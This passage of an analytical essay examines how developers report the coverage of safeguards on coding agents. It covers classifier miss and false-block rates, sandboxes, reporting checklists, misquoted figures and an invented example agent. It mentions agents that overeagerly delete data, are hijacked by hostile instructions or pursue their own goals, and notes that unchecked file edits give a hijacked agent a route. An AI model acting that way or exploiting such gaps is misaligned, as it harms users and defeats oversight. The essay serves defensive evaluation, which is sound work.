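The FTC's own summary has a smaller problem of the same sort. In its press statement, an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". If the 53% covers only AI-written text, as the analysis of the order indicates, it is the tool's recall on such text. A coin toss would also wrongly flag half of human writing, so whether the tool beats one also depends on how often it makes that error, which neither document gives.

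The FTC's order against Workado became final on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about a detector's effectiveness when it makes the claim, and must keep that evidence.

### Can a fixed rule be complete?

Although these cases involve human language or hidden objects, a fixed rule can be complete over a formally defined set, and for some rules testing can show this. For example, network connections use port numbers from 0 to 65,535, so a developer whose rule allows only port 443 can test it on every other number. Because that test covers every port the rule should block, finding no misses in it means the rule has no misses at all.

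Most sets are too large to test in full, so for those the developer needs an argument from the code. If a program runs a command only when it exactly matches one of 20 permitted strings, it refuses every other string, including those nobody has thought of. A list of forbidden strings can't give the same assurance about dangerous commands, because it lets through any that its author left out.

A claim to catch everything in a category holds only if the category is defined entirely by what the rule can observe. A rule can recognise every command that begins with "git push", but not every push that the user didn't authorise. The category also has to match the dangerous actions. A rule that catches every command beginning with "git push" still misses a push that begins with "git -C". Every relevant action has to pass through the check, the code in use has to be the code that the developer tested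 or reasoned about, and whatever enforces the rule has to be free of bugs.

Limits on what a command can do meet these conditions more easily than rules that match patterns in its text. A sandbox without network access blocks every connection, however the agent writes the command, so an agent inside it can't delete a branch on a remote server. If the operating system enforces the limit correctly, a developer can claim that the sandbox blocks all such deletions without listing the git commands that could cause them.

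But a rule that blocks all network connections also blocks harmless ones, so Codex has a reviewer that can lift the sandbox's limits. The sandbox no longer guarantees that it stops every connection once the reviewer can approve exceptions. Trębacz and colleagues describe the trade-off as giving up "determinism for expressivity". In OpenAI's snapshot, a sandbox with no exceptions would also have stopped the 713 actions that the reviewer approved.

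## What an honest report of partial coverage states

Few developers could show that their coding agent stops every dangerous action, so most can only report partial protection. Readers can badly misjudge that protection if the report leaves out even one fact they need. The table lists the facts a report needs and the mistake each one prevents.

| What the developer states | The mistake it prevents |
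|---|---|
| Threats in and out of scope | Taking a result for careless agents as protection against attackers |
| Routes that no layer examines | Taking the classifier's recall for the whole system's |
| A result for each layer and one end to end | Overlooking a weak classifier behind strong rules |
| Source, size and labelling of each test set | Taking hand-picked cases for ordinary use |
| Intervals and number of runs | Taking a chance difference for an improvement |
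| False blocks beside misses | Preferring a system that blocks nearly everything |
| Model, prompt and rule versions, with dates | Applying an old result to a changed product |
| Who ran the test and who paid for it | Taking a developer's own test for an independent one |
| Known misses | Relying on the product where it is known to fail |

### Describing the system

An honest report states which threats are in scope, because they limit what its figures can mean. Anthropic names four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it may be overeager, misjudge what a command will affect, be hijacked by hostile instructions, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned auto mode's classifier to the first two, because it had real examples of them, and argues that blocking the action works whatever the cause. But at launch it published miss rates only for overeager actions and synthetic data exfiltration.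 A reader worried about a hijacked agent deleting files can compare the threats with the results and see that no figure covers that case.

Ji and colleagues are also clear about what their test covers. It checks whether an agent exceeds what the user authorised but excludes prompt injection and exfiltration, so the 81% miss rate doesn't apply to those attacks.

A developer also has to define what counts as a stop. Claude Code's detector for hostile instructions adds a warning to what the agent reads but still passes the text on. When a subagent, a helper that handles part of the main agent's task, returns with a suspicious history, the classifier also issues only a warning. Counting these warnings as stops would make recall look higher than it is.

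Even the phrase "end to end" needs a definition. Anthropic uses it in the caption to its March results to mean both stages of the classifier. Ji and colleagues use it to mean everything the agent does, including the file edits that never reach the classifier.

Reporting counts for each route avoids this confusion. Ji and colleagues list the exempt edits and the examined actions separately, so readers can calculate a miss rate for the classifier or the whole system, whatever each rate is called.

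*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that evaluating all safeguards at once is often impractical. A developer in that position can publish the results for each layer and state that the combined figure is unknown.

### Describing the evidence

Printing the intervals lets readers check the conclusions. Ji and colleagues report a miss rate of 94.4% for prompts that named a single target (95% interval: 83.3% to 100%) and 77.6% for the broadest prompts (65.6% to 88.9%). The two intervals overlap between 83.3% and 88.9%, although Ji and colleagues write that they do not. They also warn that this comparison is exploratory and that the mix of chores explains part of the trend.

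Their results also show why misses and false blocks should be reported together. When the task moved from a low-impact to a high-impact environment, auto mode's miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. In the high-impact environment, auto mode stopped a larger share of the harmless actions (34.8%) than of the dangerous ones (25.3%), probably in part because unsafe file edits skipped the classifier.

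A count of blocks can't replace either rate. In its August announcement, Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a denial, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But the figure would be the same if all of those denials were mistakes.

The announcement is better at reporting versions, at least for the prompt-injection comparison. A footnote lists Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5 and warns that a newer release of Auto-review could change the results. The text also gives each model's reasoning effort. But Anthropic doesn't name the model behind the classifier that caught 89% of dangerous commands in the study of testers, so readers can't tell whether a later model change makes that result outdated.

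Describing a classifier's known misses helps users more than reporting only a miss rate. Anthropic explains that its classifier tends to treat a vague request as consent, so users know they can name the branches they want deleted.

### What existing norms ask for

The most detailed norm comes from medicine. STARD is a checklist of 30 items for studies of diagnostic tests, which face the same measurement problem as a classifier evaluation. Many of its items carry over with little change:

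| STARD asks for | Equivalent for a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Whether patients formed a consecutive, random or convenience series | How the dangerous actions entered the test set |
| Whether those who established the diagnosis knew the test result | Whether labellers knew the classifier's verdict |
| How the study handled unclear or missing results | What happened to requests for human review and unscored cases |
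| A diagram of the flow of participants | Counts for each route, including exempt actions |
| The severity of disease among those who have it | How blatant the dangerous actions were |
| Test results tabulated against true condition, with intervals | The table of four outcomes, with intervals |
| Funding and the role of funders | Who paid for the test and who could change it |

According to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (2015), more than 300 journals endorse STARD, and many journals require authors to submit a completed reporting checklist with their paper. The EQUATOR Network also warns against using the checklist to judge a study's design, because a researcher can report a bad study completely.

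STARD-AI, published in 2025, adds items specific to AI. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of AI reporting guidelines, warns that the extra length may discourage people from using it, and says that any benefit depends on adoption by researchers, journals and regulators.

Compliance with the original STARD was incomplete in one small sample. *Clinical Applications of Virtual and Augmented Reality in Radiology* checked 15 studies against it. Eight described how they recruited participants, and only five explained their sample size. None identified itself as a study of diagnostic accuracy, so the checklist may not have suited all of them.

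Studies of compliance with CONSORT-AI, a sister guideline for randomised trials, give more direct evidence about AI. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* found that the median trial met 86% of the AI-specific items. Every trial stated what the AI was for, but only 20% stated which version of the algorithm was tested. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, 36.5% of the trial reports fully covered an analysis of the AI's errors. Overall compliance can therefore be high even when most reports omit the version or a full error analysis, which are two of the things a reader of a classifier evaluation most needs.

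#### Guidance for AI safeguards

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is closer in subject but less specific about numbers. It recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent and which threat actors they have in mind, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and then justify the conclusion that the safeguards are sufficient. The evidence can concern single safeguards or all of them combined, and outside parties should gather or assess it. The process is voluntary, and AISI's summary doesn't set requirements for sample sizes, intervals or false-block rates.

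The principles haven't produced a common standard. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. It recommends reporting results by type of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on harmless prompts. It also recommends assessing each major way of deploying a model separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Coding agents need separate assessments too, because a user's settings determine what reaches the classifier. GovAI adds that current evaluations mostly test model-level safeguards and don't cover all the others, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

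The US standards agency NIST has concentrated on measurement. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of voluntary practices for choosing and running benchmarks and for analysing and reporting the results. Evaluators who follow the draft would give confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. In a companion document, NIST used results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show that a more elaborate statistical model can often quantify uncertainty more precisely. A further draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations.

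International guidance barely covers this subject. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for automated evaluations, excludes from its scope adversarial testing of safeguards, the interpretation of results, and evaluations of agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to agent evaluations. A developer who follows NAAIMES might therefore run a benchmark well and still have no guidance on reporting which dangerous actions the safeguards never examine.

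#### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but small online platforms to publish yearly reports on their content moderation. A platform that uses automated moderation must include indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error, and the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. But the article doesn't define accuracy or error. A platform that counts only the removals it later reversed can report an error rate without looking for misses, as can a team that reviews only blocked actions.

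A 2021 EU regulation comes closer to separating fixed matching from classifiers. It temporarily allowed messaging services to scan for child sexual abuse material. Services can find known images by matching them against a database, but they need a classifier to recognise new ones. The regulation called for services to report the false positives of the different technologies they used. That should keep a matching system's very low error rate from hiding a classifier's higher one, but false positives don't show how much material either system missed.

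### How a figure loses its scope

A carefully qualified figure can lose its qualifier when someone else repeats it. In their abstract, Ji and colleagues describe Anthropic's 0.4% false-block rate and 17% miss rate as measured "on production traffic". This is roughly right for the 0.4%, which came from ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. But the 17% came from 52 actions that Anthropic selected from sessions where somebody had denied or flagged something.

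In their introduction, Ji and colleagues write that both rates come from "real overeager" actions, but only the 17% does. Each description attributes both figures to one source, though Anthropic used a different dataset for each. A reader of the abstract would conclude that auto mode misses about one in six dangerous actions in everyday use, but nobody has measured that rate.

The second error concerns Apollo Research's attacks on the classifier. Anthropic reported that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on the attacks Apollo had shared and the held-out attacks combined. One trade report says the drop was "on a held-out attack set", which makes the result sound more independent than it was, because Anthropic had used the shared attacks to improve the classifier.

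The same article omits another qualifier in the summary at the top, which gives 6.3% as a share of all manually approved sessions. In the body, the comparison of 6.3% and 2.4% comes from flagged sessions. This mistake is easy to make because Anthropic's announcement identifies the flagged sessions in one sentence and gives the two percentages in the next, so anyone who copies only the second sentence leaves out the restriction.

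The qualifier therefore belongs in the same sentence as the number. That won't always be enough. Anthropic's sentence about the fall from 12% to 7% names both sets, and the trade report still got it wrong. It helps to make the qualifier part of what is counted, as in "The classifier missed about 9 of 52 overeager actions that people had noticed," which is hard to mistake for a rate on production traffic. Anthropic could also have helped by publishing a miss rate for the held-out set, because a writer looking for that figure would then have had the right one to copy.

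### One result in three versions

Suppose an outside firm tests an invented coding agent, Larch, on 300 dangerous actions that the firm wrote. Sixty of them are edits to project files, which no layer examines. Fixed rules stop 90 of the others, and the remaining 150 go to the classifier, which stops 120. In total, Larch stops 210 of the 300, or 70%. It also blocks 20 of 2,000 harmless actions.

A misleading statement of this result would be:

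> Larch's layered safety system stops 88% of dangerous actions.

The 88% is 210 out of 240, so it leaves out the 60 file edits. The sentence also reads as a fact about the product in general, with no sign that the figure comes from a test.

An accurate version could be nearly unreadable:

> Larch 4.2 (rule set 31, classifier prompt 9, model snapshot of 20 July 2026) had an end-to-end recall of 70.0% (95% CI 64.6–74.9%, n = 300, single run) on a held-out synthetic set written externally. Coverage was 80.0%, classifier layer recall was 80.0% (CI 72.9–85.6%, n = 150), and the false-block rate was 1.0% (CI 0.6–1.5%, n = 2,000). These results are for default permissions and exclude prompt injection.

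All of this belongs in the full report, but hardly anyone would repeat it correctly. A short version can still be accurate:

> In an outside firm's test in August 2026, Larch 4.2 stopped 210 of 300 dangerous actions. Of the 90 it missed, 60 were edits to project files, which Larch doesn't check. It also blocked 20 of 2,000 harmless actions. The test didn't include hostile instructions hidden in files or web pages.

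The first sentence gives the date, the tester, the version and the size of the test, so it still makes sense if someone copies it alone. If a headline writer shortens it to "Larch stops 70%", the claim is too general, but the figure still accounts for the actions that no layer examined. The short version leaves out the intervals and the results for each layer, which are in the full report.

### The costs of disclosure

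Publishing gaps may help attackers, since someone who learns that Larch doesn't check file edits knows which actions a hijacked agent should take. It doesn't add to the risk from an agent that is merely overeager, because that agent isn't looking for gaps. Secrecy also offers little protection for coding agents, because anyone can install the product and see which actions go through, and vendors already document many of the exemptions because users need to know about them. Users rarely run such tests, so many will learn about a gap only if the developer tells them. A team that knows file edits go unchecked can write a deny rule for its most important files.

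This reply is weaker when a gap is hard to find. A prompt that gets past the classifiers against biological weapons could save an attacker weeks of work, so the developer shouldn't publish it. AISI accepts that developers needn't share every commercially sensitive detail with everyone involved, and suggests that they show their full justification to relevant outside parties and publish a version that may be redacted. The same arrangement can work for details that would help an attacker.

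Developers can redact the description of an attack without removing it from the count. Suppose 12 of the 90 attacks that Larch missed used a trick that its developer hasn't fixed yet. The developer can keep the trick secret and still report 210 stops out of 300, or 70%. Removing the 12 cases would raise the rate to 210 out of 288, or 73%, and readers couldn't tell.

Developers who disclose their classifier's weaknesses may look worse than those who don't. Anthropic published its 17% miss rate and added that, for someone who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". Critics and competitors can quote both. Cursor's account of its own classifier gives no miss rate, so they have nothing comparable to quote against it. A hurried buyer might well prefer the product with no published miss rate.

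Buyers can treat an unpublished miss rate as unknown, not as zero, and ask the vendor for it. Large customers could require the same figures from every vendor, which would remove the advantage of withholding them. NIST hopes that better evaluation practices will inform procurement generally. Regulators can punish unsupported claims, as the FTC's cases against Evolv and Workado show, but a company that publishes no figure has made no claim about it for them to punish. Until customers or regulators require these figures, some developers who publish them will probably lose sales.

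Requiring only a miss rate wouldn't be enough, because a developer who looks harder for misses will find more of them. If every vendor published only a percentage, the one with the easiest test would look best. GovAI's proposal for shared benchmarks would give vendors less to gain from choosing an easy test, particularly if an outside body kept some of the cases hidden. Any shared set would still leave out some of the dangers a particular customer faces.
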